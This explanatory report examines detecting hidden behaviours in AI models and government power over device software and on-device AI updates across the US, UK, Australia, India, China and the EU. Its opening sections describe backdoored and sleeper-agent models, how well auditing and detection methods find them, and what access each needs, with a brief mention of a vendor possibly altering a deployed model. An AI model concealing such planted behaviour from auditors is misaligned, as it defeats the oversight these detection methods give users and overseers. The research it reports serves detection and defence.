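*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. The imitation learns nothing about the hidden behaviour from ordinary prompts, so prompts close to the condition that triggers it should stand out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the suspicious prompts, the method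 scored 0.78 for one planted behaviour, against 0.18 for a random order. For a reconstruction of Anthropic's sleeper agent, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17.

The researchers had by hand added a few groups of test prompts that they knew were close to the hidden conditions. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts anyway, which is plausible for common topics but less so for obscure ones. Haselhorst and colleagues also searched one of their own backdoored models for the memorised text that Microsoft's scanner relies on, and found only weak evidence of it.

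How easily an investigator can find a hidden behaviour depends largely on what they already know. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who knew the hidden condition that triggered the behaviour could use the model's internal activity to separate affected prompts from others almost perfectly. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known bad behaviour and tried to work out what triggered it. They succeeded with toy models but failed in more realistic settings. An owner who suspects an update usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

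The methods also differ in the access they require.

| Method | What the tester needs | Does someone with only a phone have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random test prompts | A way to send requests and read answers | Yes, if an app on the phone accepts free requests |
| Auditing by chat (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Many conversations and control over the model's instructions | Partly, through an app written for the purpose |
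| Best tool in *AuditBench* | A way to have the model continue raw text outside the chat format | Probably not through the vendor's normal interface |
| Microsoft's scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files and a computer that can run them and record internal activity | No |
| Imitation by a clean model (Haselhorst and colleagues) | The weights, a trusted model to compare with, and hardware for training | No |
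| Search for a hidden objective (Anthropic) | Chat, internal activity and the training data | No |
| Audit before release (Treutlein and colleagues) | The model before customers receive it, and staff who know how the company uses it | No |

Specialists can sometimes learn more about a model than an ordinary owner can. Researchers have already extracted and catalogued Apple's model files, and anyone who runs an open-weight model has its weights. Specialists could compare an updated phone model with its previous version, but Android phones soon delete the old one. The vendor has everything in the table. That access helps the vendor catch an intruder or an insider, but it doesn't protect customers from a change the vendor makes on purpose or under a government's order, unless the vendor gives outsiders the same access.

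### Planted or accidental

A tester who finds odd behaviour still has to work out whether it was deliberate. Microsoft notes that behaviour that looks like a backdoor can come from "malicious activities or benign failures". Training on new data or compressing the weights to fit a phone can make a model worse at a subject nobody had considered. The guardrail that blocked a question about the snooker player Judd Trump looked like political censorship but was probably a clumsy filter.

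CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that a Chinese model wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned certain politically sensitive subjects, but it does not settle the cause. The American security company tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025. It ran the published weights itself, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the result. The researchers combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions of whom the code was for and repeated every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests. Without any such description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. Mentions of the Uyghurs or the religious movement Falun Gong also led to significantly less secure code, although none of these details had any bearing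 on the tasks.

The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, and among 121 descriptions a few would stand out by chance. Another language model judged the code, and its verdicts matched a human expert's on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. The pattern across several topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive is more convincing than any one percentage. It would also be nearly invisible to a user, because DeepSeek-R1 writes vulnerable code in almost a fifth of cases anyway, so one bad answer doesn't prove that the topic had an effect. A tester would have to suspect the topic first, and would then need roughly 400 answers with it and 400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size at the usual level of statistical significance.

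CrowdStrike did not have enough information to establish the cause. Its researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. They thought the security flaws were more likely an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the government's political line, as Chinese rules on AI content require. That training may have taught the model to associate the groups with bad things in general, and the association may then have affected the code it wrote for them.

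Whether a behaviour has a sharp boundary or spreads to related subjects is weak evidence of whether someone planted it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that planted behaviour often appeared under conditions that only resembled the intended one, and accidental behaviour can be confined to something as narrow as one player's surname. If someone benefits from the behaviour, that is a reason to look harder, though almost any bias on a political subject will suit somebody. It would be more suspicious if only certain people's devices received the altered model, once the vendor had ruled out the ordinary reasons for such differences.

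Investigators can get better evidence from how the vendor made the model. The vendor could repeat the training from its records and see whether the behaviour returns. If it does, the cause is probably in the data or the procedure, and investigators can look for the examples responsible and for whoever added them. If it doesn't, someone may have altered the weights after training, although chance differences between training runs could also explain the result. Records of who changed the model and who approved the release would help investigators decide between these explanations.

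DeepSeek-R1's training data could largely settle the question, but DeepSeek published the model's weights without it. Many examples of flawed code for Tibetan or Uyghur customers would point to intent, while political material with no code in it would support CrowdStrike's explanation.

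## Government orders to change software

A government needs legal authority to compel an update. The laws that could provide it grew out of disputes over wiretaps, locked phones and encrypted messages, and do not single out AI models. But models reach devices through the same update channels as other software, so a law broad enough to cover software updates may also cover model updates.

### United States: one locked iPhone

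In December 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and died in a shootout with police the same day. The FBI got a warrant to search Farook's work iPhone. His employer, the county, owned the phone and agreed to the search, but the FBI did not have the passcode. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a collection of US court records, the phone had a feature that erased its data after ten wrong passcodes. On 16 February 2016, prosecutors asked a court to make Apple help, without giving Apple a chance to respond, and Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed an order the same day.

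The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to disable a phone's automatic erasure, let the FBI enter passcode guesses electronically, and remove any software delay between guesses. A computer could then have tried every four-digit code in a short time. Apple could comply by supplying a signed file that would run from the phone's temporary memory and leave the operating system and stored data unchanged. The file would include the phone's unique identifier so that it worked only on that phone. Apple could use a different method if the government agreed, and had five business days to object that the order was unreasonably burdensome.

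Like a targeted update, the file would have been genuine Apple software, signed with the real key, for a single device. Its signature would have been tied to the phone's chip number, as in Apple's ordinary system updates. However, the FBI already had Farook's phone and could load the file by hand. To change a phone that its owner is still using, a vendor would have to deliver the file remotely and hope the owner did not notice.

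Prosecutors based their request on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work, as long as these are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In 1977 the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help record the numbers a suspect dialled. Under that precedent, a court considers how closely the company is connected to the case, how much the order would burden it, and whether the investigation needs its help.

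Apple's control over updates was central to the government's argument on all three points. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California noted in its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that iPhones run only software that Apple has signed, and that Apple keeps sending updates to phones long after it sells them. Prosecutors argued that Apple was therefore not a bystander and that nobody else could do the job. Apple had estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, which prosecutors called modest for a company with 100,000 employees. They also cited a 1980 decision in which an appeals court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to program twelve computers to trace calls. By this reasoning, the more tightly a vendor controls what its devices run, the stronger the case for ordering it to use that control.

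Apple argued that Congress had never given courts this power, and that CALEA, a 1994 wiretapping law, limited the help companies must give. iClarified, a news site, quoted Apple's objection that courts had never claimed authority to make outsiders "become de facto government agents in ongoing criminal investigations". Apple also argued that code is a form of speech, so forcing it to write code would violate the First Amendment. According to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016), Apple warned that later orders might make it turn on a phone's microphone or camera for surveillance. That would have been much closer to a secret update than what the FBI was requesting.

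The two sides also disagreed about whether one order would endanger other iPhones. Prosecutors argued that if a thief stole the file and changed the identifier, Apple's signature would become invalid and other phones would refuse to run it. The signature check protects against theft but not against further court orders, because once the program existed, a court could order Apple to change the identifier and sign it again for another phone. Prosecutors replied that the judge should consider only the burden of the order in front of her. They added that Apple was used to such work, having handled 27,000 requests about devices in the first half of 2015.

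In a footnote, prosecutors said that Apple could, if it preferred, hand over its source code and signing key and let the FBI write the software. They had not asked for this because they thought Apple would like it even less. As precedent, they cited a 2014 decision in which an appeals court upheld penalties against the email company Lavabit for withholding an encryption key. That decision is weak support for demanding a signing key, because the court ruled largely on the ground that Lavabit had raised its objections too late. Handing over the key would be much riskier than having Apple write the software, because the government could then sign software for other phones without asking Apple again.

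Thirteen days after Judge Pym's order, Magistrate Judge James Orenstein in New York refused a similar request. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*, that case began in October 2015, when the government wanted Apple to bypass the lock screen of Jun Feng, a suspect in a methamphetamine investigation. Orenstein concluded that the All Writs Act could not give the government a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant. The request was technically easier to meet than the one in California, because Feng's phone ran an older version of iOS, from which Apple could extract data without writing new software. In California, prosecutors argued that Orenstein had applied the wrong test, and that inaction by Congress does not take away a power the courts already have.

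No higher court chose between these views. On 21 March 2016, the day before the hearing in California, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into Farook's phone. A week later it reported success and withdrew its request, and the court cancelled the order. In April the government dropped its appeal in New York after someone supplied the passcode to Feng's phone. In 2020 it asked Apple to help with two iPhones that had belonged to a gunman at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida, but the FBI eventually unlocked them itself. Orenstein's refusal is still the fullest ruling on the question, but a magistrate judge's decision does not bind other courts.

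The San Bernardino case was public. The All Writs Act does not require secrecy, although a judge can seal a case. Orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act are normally secret and can require a company to give technical help in a way that protects that secrecy. No published ruling has settled whether such help can include signing an altered update.

### United Kingdom: notices that companies may not reveal

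Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or keep the ability to help with surveillance warrants. This can include removing encryption that the company itself applied. The Home Secretary must first consult the company and consider the cost, technical feasibility and number of users affected. A Judicial Commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve the notice. Officials still need a separate warrant or authorisation to obtain anyone's data. The company can ask for a review, but cannot reveal that the notice exists without the government's permission.

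Since an amendment in 2024, ministers can also require a company to tell them before it changes a service in a way that would reduce its ability to help with warrants. The government said this gave it no veto over new products. But another part of the amendment bars a company that has asked for a review of a notice from making such changes until the review is over. Ministers could therefore learn of a planned security feature, issue a notice against it, and keep it off people's devices for months without formally banning it. Even moving an AI feature from a company's servers to the phone might count as a relevant change, because the company would no longer have the text to hand over.

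The best-known notice concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional Apple feature that keeps the encryption keys for iCloud backups and other files on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read those files even with a warrant. In February 2025 The Washington Post reported that Britain had ordered Apple to provide access to such data. Apple withdrew the feature in the UK later that month. It said in its announcement that "we have never built a backdoor or master key", but declined to give the reason for the withdrawal. According to The Record, the law would have forbidden Apple to name a notice as the cause.

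Apple also challenged the government before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office argued that even the existence of the claim should be secret. The judges rejected that argument in April 2025 (Singh and Johnson, 2025), so the public learned that Apple was suing over the power to issue notices. The judges did not confirm that Apple had received one.

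For the next year and a half, the public had to rely on leaks and American politicians for news of the case. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door". Ten days later Computer Weekly reported that, according to a court filing, the order would cover iCloud customers anywhere in the world (recounted in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*). In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

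On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice. The judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), had to decide whether admitting this would damage national security. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), they found that the government had failed to show any such damage and had already departed from its own policy of silence. They inferred that it had authorised officials to brief the press, and it had also let Apple brief members of the US administration. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, as the judges noted, anyone could find out about the notice by asking Google's chatbot.

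The contents of the notice are still secret. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful and expects to hold a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple is challenging the notice on five grounds, and the judges can hear at least two of them entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside the UK. The other, which matters more for software updates, is whether the government can use a notice to regulate the security a company offers its customers. If Apple loses on that point, ministers will have a firmer basis for influencing how products work before anyone is under suspicion.

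Nothing published about the notice involves an AI model or an altered file sent to selected phones. A notice must be meant to help with warrants and similar authorisations, so it would be an unlikely way to make a model give biased answers. Investigators might have more use for a model that already reads messages on the phone, but no public case has tested whether a notice can require changes to such a model.

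### Australia: the ban on systemic weaknesses

The text of Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 comes closest to addressing targeted updates. The Act covers companies that make devices or develop and update software for people in Australia. Agencies can ask a company for voluntary help, or issue a technical assistance notice that compels it to use an ability it already has. Only the Attorney-General can compel a company to build a new ability, by issuing a technical capability notice that the communications minister must approve. A judge does not have to approve this notice, but the company can demand that a technical expert and a former judge assess it. The notice cannot make a company build a new way to remove its own encryption.

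None of these measures may require a company to introduce a "systemic weakness" into electronic protection, or stop it from repairing one. The act defines this as a weakness that affects "a whole class of technology", but excludes a weakness that the company introduces selectively into technology connected with a particular person. Such technology includes an update to software on that person's device.

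Even a weakness aimed at one person is forbidden if it is likely to endanger the security of other people's information, for example by creating a material risk that an unauthorised third party gains access to it. The government considered this boundary workable because investigators could get help with a suspect's phone while everyone else's stayed secure. Technology companies and security researchers objected that the terms were vague. "A whole class of technology" could mean every smartphone, every iPhone or every iPhone with a certain chip, and the broader the class, the more a company can be made to do without affecting all of it. They also argued, as Apple had in the San Bernardino case, that a tool built for one phone puts others at risk simply by existing.

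James Renwick, then Australia's independent monitor of national security law, reviewed the act in 2020. He considered the powers necessary but recommended clearer definitions. He also wanted an independent body, rather than the Attorney-General or the agencies, to approve compulsory notices. He thought companies and the public would trust the system more if someone outside government made the decision.

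The ban may also not cover some harmful changes to AI models. It applies to weakening "electronic protection", which includes encryption and the checks that confirm a user's identity. Making a model summarise messages less accurately, or stop warning about a certain kind of scam, might not weaken either. Other limits in the act could still block such a change. For example, a notice must be proportionate and serve a purpose such as investigating serious crime or protecting national security.

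Anyone who reveals a notice without permission can face up to five years in prison, though companies may publish the total number they have received over a period of at least six months. The government's reports for the law's first years list voluntary requests to companies but no technical capability notices. The reports exclude ASIO, the domestic security service, so the power may still have been used.

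### India: advance notice of updates

India has considered giving officials access to software updates before users receive them. In January 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by Profit (2026), that proposed smartphone security rules would require manufacturers to notify the National Centre for Communication Security before releasing major updates and security patches, which the centre could test. The rules would also let laboratories in India review the phones' source code. According to Engadget's *India is proposing another far-reaching security rule for smartphones*, the proposals were part of a package of 83 standards drafted in 2023 that the government was considering making binding.

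The government disputed the report. The Press Information Bureau's *MeitY is conducting routine stakeholder consultations on safety and security requirements* (2026) described the talks as an ordinary part of improving phone security for more than a billion users. The bureau's fact-checkers labelled the claim about source code fake, and The Wire (2026) quoted an official statement that "no final regulations have been framed". However, the 2023 standard did require advance notice to the government of updates, and it had included a passage on source code until officials removed it in June 2025. India had not enforced the standard, and smartphones were exempt from the certification scheme it belonged to. The evidence therefore shows a written requirement and a discussion about using it, but no rule in force as of January 2026.

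Advance notice would not let officials rewrite an update, but a right to test it could become a power to delay it. Storyboard18's *India's push for tighter smartphone security* reports that MAIT, an industry group that represents Apple, Samsung, Google and Xiaomi, called the idea impractical because companies often have to release patches quickly. Advance notice also creates a security risk because early access to a patch can reveal the flaw before any phone has been fixed. It is unclear whether replacing an AI model would count as a "major" update.

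According to Arab News' *India orders smartphone makers to preload state-owned cyber safety app*, an Indian government order of 28 November 2025 gave manufacturers 90 days to install Sanchar Saathi, a government security app, on new phones and prevent users from disabling it. The order also directed them to push the app through software updates to phones already in the supply chain. The ministry sent the order privately to selected companies, but the press obtained it within days. The government defended the app as a way to block stolen phones and report fraudulent calls. Jones (2025), in *Indian government uninstalls preloaded security app plan*, reported that the government withdrew the order on 3 December after protests from politicians and privacy groups. Industry sources cited by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre said Apple had made clear it would not comply.

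| | US: All Writs Act | UK: technical capability notice | Australia: technical capability notice | India: reported proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the government can order** | Help with a search; whether this includes writing and signing new software is unsettled | Building or keeping an ability to help with warrants | Building a new ability to help investigators | Advance notice of major updates, with a right to test them |
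| **Who decides** | A judge | The Home Secretary, with a Judicial Commissioner's approval | The Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | A government security centre would receive the notice and do the testing |
| **Can the company reveal it?** | Yes, unless the court seals the case | Only with the government's permission | Only in limited cases, such as totals | Not clear from published reports |
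| **Main limit** | The burden must be reasonable and the help necessary | The notice must be necessary and proportionate | No systemic weakness in electronic protection | Not in force as of January 2026 |

### When the government fears the vendor

In 2026 the US Defense Department worried that a vendor might change a model against the government's wishes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had refused to let the department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, and Anthropic sued. In a March court filing, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation if it thought the department had violated either restriction. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, answered in a sworn statement that the company lacked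 the access to the department's systems it would need to do so, and that new versions needed approval from the government and its cloud provider.

A federal judge in California provisionally blocked the department's action in March, while an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related measure. Neither ruling was final. The models run on servers rather than consumer devices, but Ramasamy's statement suggests that the department could refuse a new version and keep the old one, a safeguard that neither Chrome nor AICore offers its users.

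### The case for and against these powers

Officials who defend these powers argue that if a judge has allowed a search, a company should not be able to defeat it through the design of its product. The San Bernardino prosecutors blamed Apple's "deliberate marketing decision" for making its phones impossible to search. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a British government spokesperson who made a similar argument after the November 2026 ruling. A judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and the spokesperson saw no reason to treat the online world differently. The spokesperson said Apple had helped the police for years, and the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". In this view, elected governments and independent judges should make such decisions, rather than company boards.

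Opponents reply that searching one home does not make other homes less secure. Liberty (2026), a British civil-rights group challenging the notices with Privacy International, cites an estimate that 40 million people in the UK use iCloud. It argues that weaker encryption would expose their bank details, health records and family photos to hackers as well as to the police. This objection is strong when a change affects every user, but less so when an update targets one suspect and need not alter anyone else's phone.

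The better objection to targeted updates is that they could make users distrust their software. In 2018 two technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation. The encryption would stay intact, but the app would have to hide the extra participant from the people talking. Companies and security experts objected that users could then no longer trust what their own software showed them. If this made people suspicious of updates, some would turn them off and miss security fixes, though nobody knows how many.

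The two sides also disagree about secrecy. The British government has long argued that confirming a notice would damage national security, and a suspect who knows how investigators get access can try to avoid it. But Martin recounts that the same two GCHQ officials expected any such scheme to become public eventually, and doubted that learning of it would make criminals abandon a service. Andrew Dwyer, who teaches information security at Royal Holloway, University of London, distinguishes a live operation from a notice that can take an encryption service away from millions of people. Investigators can keep a suspect's name secret to protect an investigation without hiding a change to a product from everyone who uses it.

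### Is there a known case involving an on-device model?

No public record shows that a government has secretly ordered a company to alter an AI model on people's devices. The San Bernardino order was about passcode protections, the British notice is about iCloud data, and India's withdrawn order was about an app.

This absence is only weak evidence that no such order exists, because a company that received one in Britain or Australia could not legally announce it. The British government took 21 months to confirm a notice that newspapers had already described. The known orders also had visible effects. Apple had to remove a feature that customers knew by name, and Indian phone owners would have found a new app on their screens. Users would not see a slightly different set of weights or a longer filter list. A public log of every model file a vendor releases could reveal that an unusual version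 existed, even if the company had to stay silent about the reason.

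## Government content rules inside on-device models

A state may want a filter on millions of devices that blocks or looks for particular content, not just help with one suspect's phone. It can require this openly, and owners may still be unable to read the filter's rules, which can change with every update. China's conditions for Apple's AI features are the most advanced example. Apple designed a content detector in 2021 and then dropped it, and British and European lawmakers are now debating others.

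### Apple Intelligence in China: the reported filter

Apple released its first AI features in October 2024, but not in mainland China. According to The Next Web's *Apple trained its own AI model for China*, companies there must register every generative model they offer to the public and meet the state's strict censorship requirements.

The most detailed account of how Apple would meet those requirements is a Bloomberg report from February 2025. According to 9to5Mac's *Report reveals details of how Apple Intelligence will work in China*, Bloomberg's sources said the Chinese technology company Alibaba would build an on-device system to analyse and modify Apple's models so that their output complied with government rules. If the government wanted to change what users were told, it could request this through Alibaba. A device that detected an outdated model would switch off Apple Intelligence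 until it had automatically downloaded the new one in the background. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Plan for China Detailed in New Report* adds that the filtering would happen without the user knowing. Only devices sold in China would have the system.

The switch-off rule may matter more than the filter. Outside China, an iPhone owner who declines a system update still has a working model. Under the reported design, a Chinese owner who kept the old model would lose the AI features, so everyone still using them would be subject to the current rules. The rule would also make versions harder to compare, because the old model would stop answering once a new one was required.

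Bloomberg's sources were less clear about what Alibaba's system would modify. It might change the model's weights, or it might only check each answer before the user sees it. A check on answers would be easier to revise than the weights.

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, publicly confirmed the partnership in February 2025. The details of the filter and the switch-off came from unnamed people describing a plan that may have changed since.

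Text in a test version of iOS 27 supports part of their account. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) reported in August that the text referred to a required "security mechanism" from a local company that it did not name. The phone would download and update this mechanism automatically. It would process requests itself, without sending them to Apple or the local company, though Apple would collect some information anonymously and share it in aggregate. The text is good evidence that Apple was preparing a separately updated Chinese component, but it does not show what the component blocks or whether officials can request changes to it.

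In December, MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) described the mechanism as a content filter for devices whose model numbers end in CH/A, the code for mainland China. It said these devices keep the Chinese version abroad, so a phone bought in Shanghai would still have the filter in Paris. MacDailyNews gave no source for this, but it fits Bloomberg's report that the rules depend on where Apple sold the device.

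### Apple Intelligence in China: approvals and release

Regulators and Apple have confirmed the approvals and the timetable but have disclosed much less about the filter. China's cyberspace regulator registered Apple's on-device AI service for iPhones in July 2026, according to the state-owned China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (Cheng, 2026). ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* reported that Alibaba and the search company Baidu confirmed they were working with Apple but did not explain how they would divide the work.

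In October the South China Morning Post reported that the industry ministry had granted permits for adding two families of Alibaba models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, to iPhones (*Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). On 9 November the regulator's Shanghai office announced that Apple had also registered the service for tablets, and test versions for the iPad and Mac followed a week later.

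Apple announced on 31 October that developers could test the features from 4 November and that the public would get them in December with iOS 27.3. Users will be able to use Qwen through Siri, the writing tools and Visual Intelligence, which identifies things seen through the camera. Apple promised to ask permission before sending Qwen a question, document or image, and users can leave the connection off. Alibaba promised not to train its models on these exchanges. These choices apply to Qwen, and China Daily's account of the announcement does not mention the security mechanism or a way to turn it off.

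According to PChome电脑之家's *国行版苹果智能更新上线 需预留7GB存储空间* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, the test version's features do not work until the phone has downloaded up to 7 gigabytes of required data. That is consistent with a locally stored model and a separate filter, but the size alone isn't enough to establish what the files do.

The public version had not shipped by 2 December, when MacDailyNews still listed it as due later that month. The evidence about the filter therefore comes from plans and test versions.

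An accident earlier in 2026 had already shown that Apple can withdraw such a model after people have downloaded it. Some owners of mainland iPhones running iOS 26.4 were able to turn on Apple Intelligence. The option soon disappeared, and users who already had the model lost access to it, City News Service reported. Apple called it a software glitch and said the actual launch depended on regulatory approval. A company that can revoke access this quickly could plausibly build the switch-off for outdated models that Bloomberg described, though the incident doesn't confirm Bloomberg's account.

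### Where the accounts of Apple's Chinese model conflict

Reports differ on whose model powers Apple's AI features in China. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's help. MacRumors' *Apple Trained Own AI Model for China Market With Help From Alibaba* presented this as a break with an earlier strategy of relying on Chinese models, but Bloomberg reported that Apple's own models were the starting point all along. MacDailyNews says Qwen powers almost every feature, including notification summaries, while Apple's announcement describes a narrower, optional role for it.

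Baidu's role has also changed. Bloomberg's sources expected it to supply Visual Intelligence, but Apple has now announced Qwen for that feature. The Next Web reports that Baidu's role is to provide the search functions.

Most of this would be consistent if Apple's model ran on the phone and handled tasks such as summaries, Qwen answered the requests users chose to send it, and a local company supplied the filter. No company has confirmed the whole arrangement.

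Who trained the model matters for anyone trying to detect the censorship. If Apple trained a model to follow Chinese rules, some of the restrictions may be in the weights and might affect unrelated answers, as CrowdStrike suspected had happened with DeepSeek-R1. In that case, removing the filter would not produce the model Apple sells elsewhere.

There is a reasonable case for Apple's compromise. Competing phones in China are subject to the same rules, so buyers could not escape them by avoiding the iPhone. If the text in the test version is accurate, many requests will also stay on the phone, which protects users better than sending everything to a company's servers. But a filter on the device can still control what people read, even if no one sees their questions.

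### Apple's 2021 plan to detect abuse images

In August 2021 Apple announced a detector for known images of child sexual abuse, to be introduced first in the United States. The phone would check only photos it was about to upload to iCloud Photos, Apple's online photo storage. Other companies already ran similar checks on their servers and reported far more material. In 2020 Apple sent 265 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for these reports, while Facebook sent about 20 million. Apple wanted to find this material without its servers examining everyone's photos.

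An ordinary hash is poorly suited to the task because it changes completely when someone crops or compresses a picture. Apple therefore used NeuralHash, a small neural network that gives similar-looking pictures the same short code. Child-safety organisations would compute these codes for known abuse images, and Apple would encrypt the list and include it in the operating system.

Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its code, check it against the encrypted list, and attach the result in an encrypted packet that Apple called a safety voucher. The cryptography hid the result from both the phone and its owner. Apple's servers could open the matching packets only once an account had about 30 of them. An Apple employee would then look at low-resolution copies of those photos and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report it to NCMEC.

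Apple set the threshold at 30 matches to protect people from accidental matches. It assumed that one harmless photo in a million might match by mistake. A library of 100,000 photos would contain 0.1 false matches on average, and if the errors were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be less than 1 in 10^60. Errors are not fully independent, because people keep many nearly identical shots. Apple's public target was much less extreme, at a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account.

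The threshold would also have offered some protection against misuse. If a government had added a single banned leaflet to the list, a person with one copy would have stayed far below 30 matches. But Apple had chosen the threshold and could change it.

Apple also tried to limit who could control the list. It would contain only codes submitted independently by at least two child-safety organisations under different governments. Apple promised to ship the same list to every device inside the signed operating system and never to update it through a separate download. With each system version, it would publish a fingerprint of the encrypted list, which owners could compare with the one on their phone.

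These commitments were stronger than those Apple has made for its language models, some of whose files are downloaded separately. The Chinese security mechanism would do nearly the opposite and update itself outside the main system releases.

The fingerprint could show that everyone had the same list, or that the list had changed, but not what was on it. The encryption hid the codes, and outsiders could not lawfully collect the original images to check them. Apple offered to let auditors confirm that the list came only from entries the organisations shared, but the auditors would still have had to trust the organisations about the pictures. Keeping the list secret makes sense, because abusers could otherwise test which of their images it contained, but it also prevents honest owners from checking what their phones scan for.

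*Bugs in our Pockets*, written by 14 security researchers in October 2021, objected to on-device scanning altogether. Police normally need a reason to suspect someone before searching their belongings, but a scanner on the device would search everyone. The researchers called this bulk surveillance, even though a machine did the searching. They also argued that it crossed a boundary by searching what people keep on their own devices, whereas server scanning searches only what they give a company. Apple's restriction of scanning to photos being uploaded to iCloud partly answered this objection, since those photos were about to reach its servers anyway. The critics replied that the restriction was a policy, and that a later version could examine every photo on the phone.

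Critics also doubted the detector's reliability. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted an early version of NeuralHash from iOS, and others soon produced unrelated pictures with identical codes. Apple answered that the extracted version was not final, that a second, secret check on its servers would catch such pictures, and that a person would review any matches before any report. Those safeguards reduced the risk of a false accusation, but abusers could still avoid the detector by turning off iCloud Photos.

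Apple paused the plan in September 2021 after protests from security researchers and civil-rights groups. It abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to a post linked from *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). When a child-safety group pressed Apple to reconsider in 2023, the company replied, much as its critics had argued, that scanning could lead to "a slippery slope of unintended consequences" and that searching for one kind of content would make bulk surveillance possible.

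Apple kept another tool, Communication Safety, which detects nude pictures on children's devices and blurs them. It warns the child and does not report anyone to Apple or the police.

### Britain's proposal to block nude images

The British government wants to require a much more extensive version of that kind of tool. On 9 September 2026 it announced a law that would make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images. According to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026), detection would be on by default and would cover every feature of the device, including the camera and other companies' apps. Adults would have to prove their age through a robust check before they could take, view or send such images.

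Ministers had been negotiating with Apple and Google since June and acknowledged progress, but decided that the companies' offers did not go far enough. At the time of the announcement, they were still preparing the legislation and left open the possibility of dropping it if the companies acted voluntarily.

The child-protection case is strong. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, found that 91% of the reports it handled in 2024 contained pictures children had made themselves. Groomers and blackmailers often get a child to make such a picture, and once they have it, nobody can reliably recover every copy. Blocking the camera would prevent the harm. Reports of sexual extortion to Report Remove, the charity's service for children, rose from 19 in 2022 to 394 in 2025. Some of that increase may be because more children learned about the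 service, but the charity recorded more sexual extortion reports in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

It also makes sense for the protection to be automatic, because a child under pressure to send pictures is unlikely to turn on a filter first, and many parents do not know the setting exists.

*UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn that it amounts to scanning. To block nudity in every app, the phone would have to analyse the pictures in each one, including encrypted messengers. The filter would also apply to adults who had not proved their age. But the analysis would happen on the device, and the published principles call for blocking pictures and do not require reporting anyone. This makes the proposal considerably less intrusive than a system that can lead to a police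 investigation.

Because the law is supposed to stop pictures that don't exist yet, the phone would need a classifier that judges whether a new picture contains nudity, rather than a list of known images. Someone would have to decide how the classifier treats medical photos, art and breastfeeding, and those decisions would reach users as weights and thresholds. Meeting the "impossible" standard would also require frequent updates, since teenagers would keep finding pictures that the classifier missed.

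### The European Union's child abuse regulation

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a regulation, which opponents call Chat Control, that could have required messaging services to scan even end-to-end encrypted messages. Only the sender and recipient can read such messages, so in practice the scanning would have had to happen on their devices, before encryption or after decryption.

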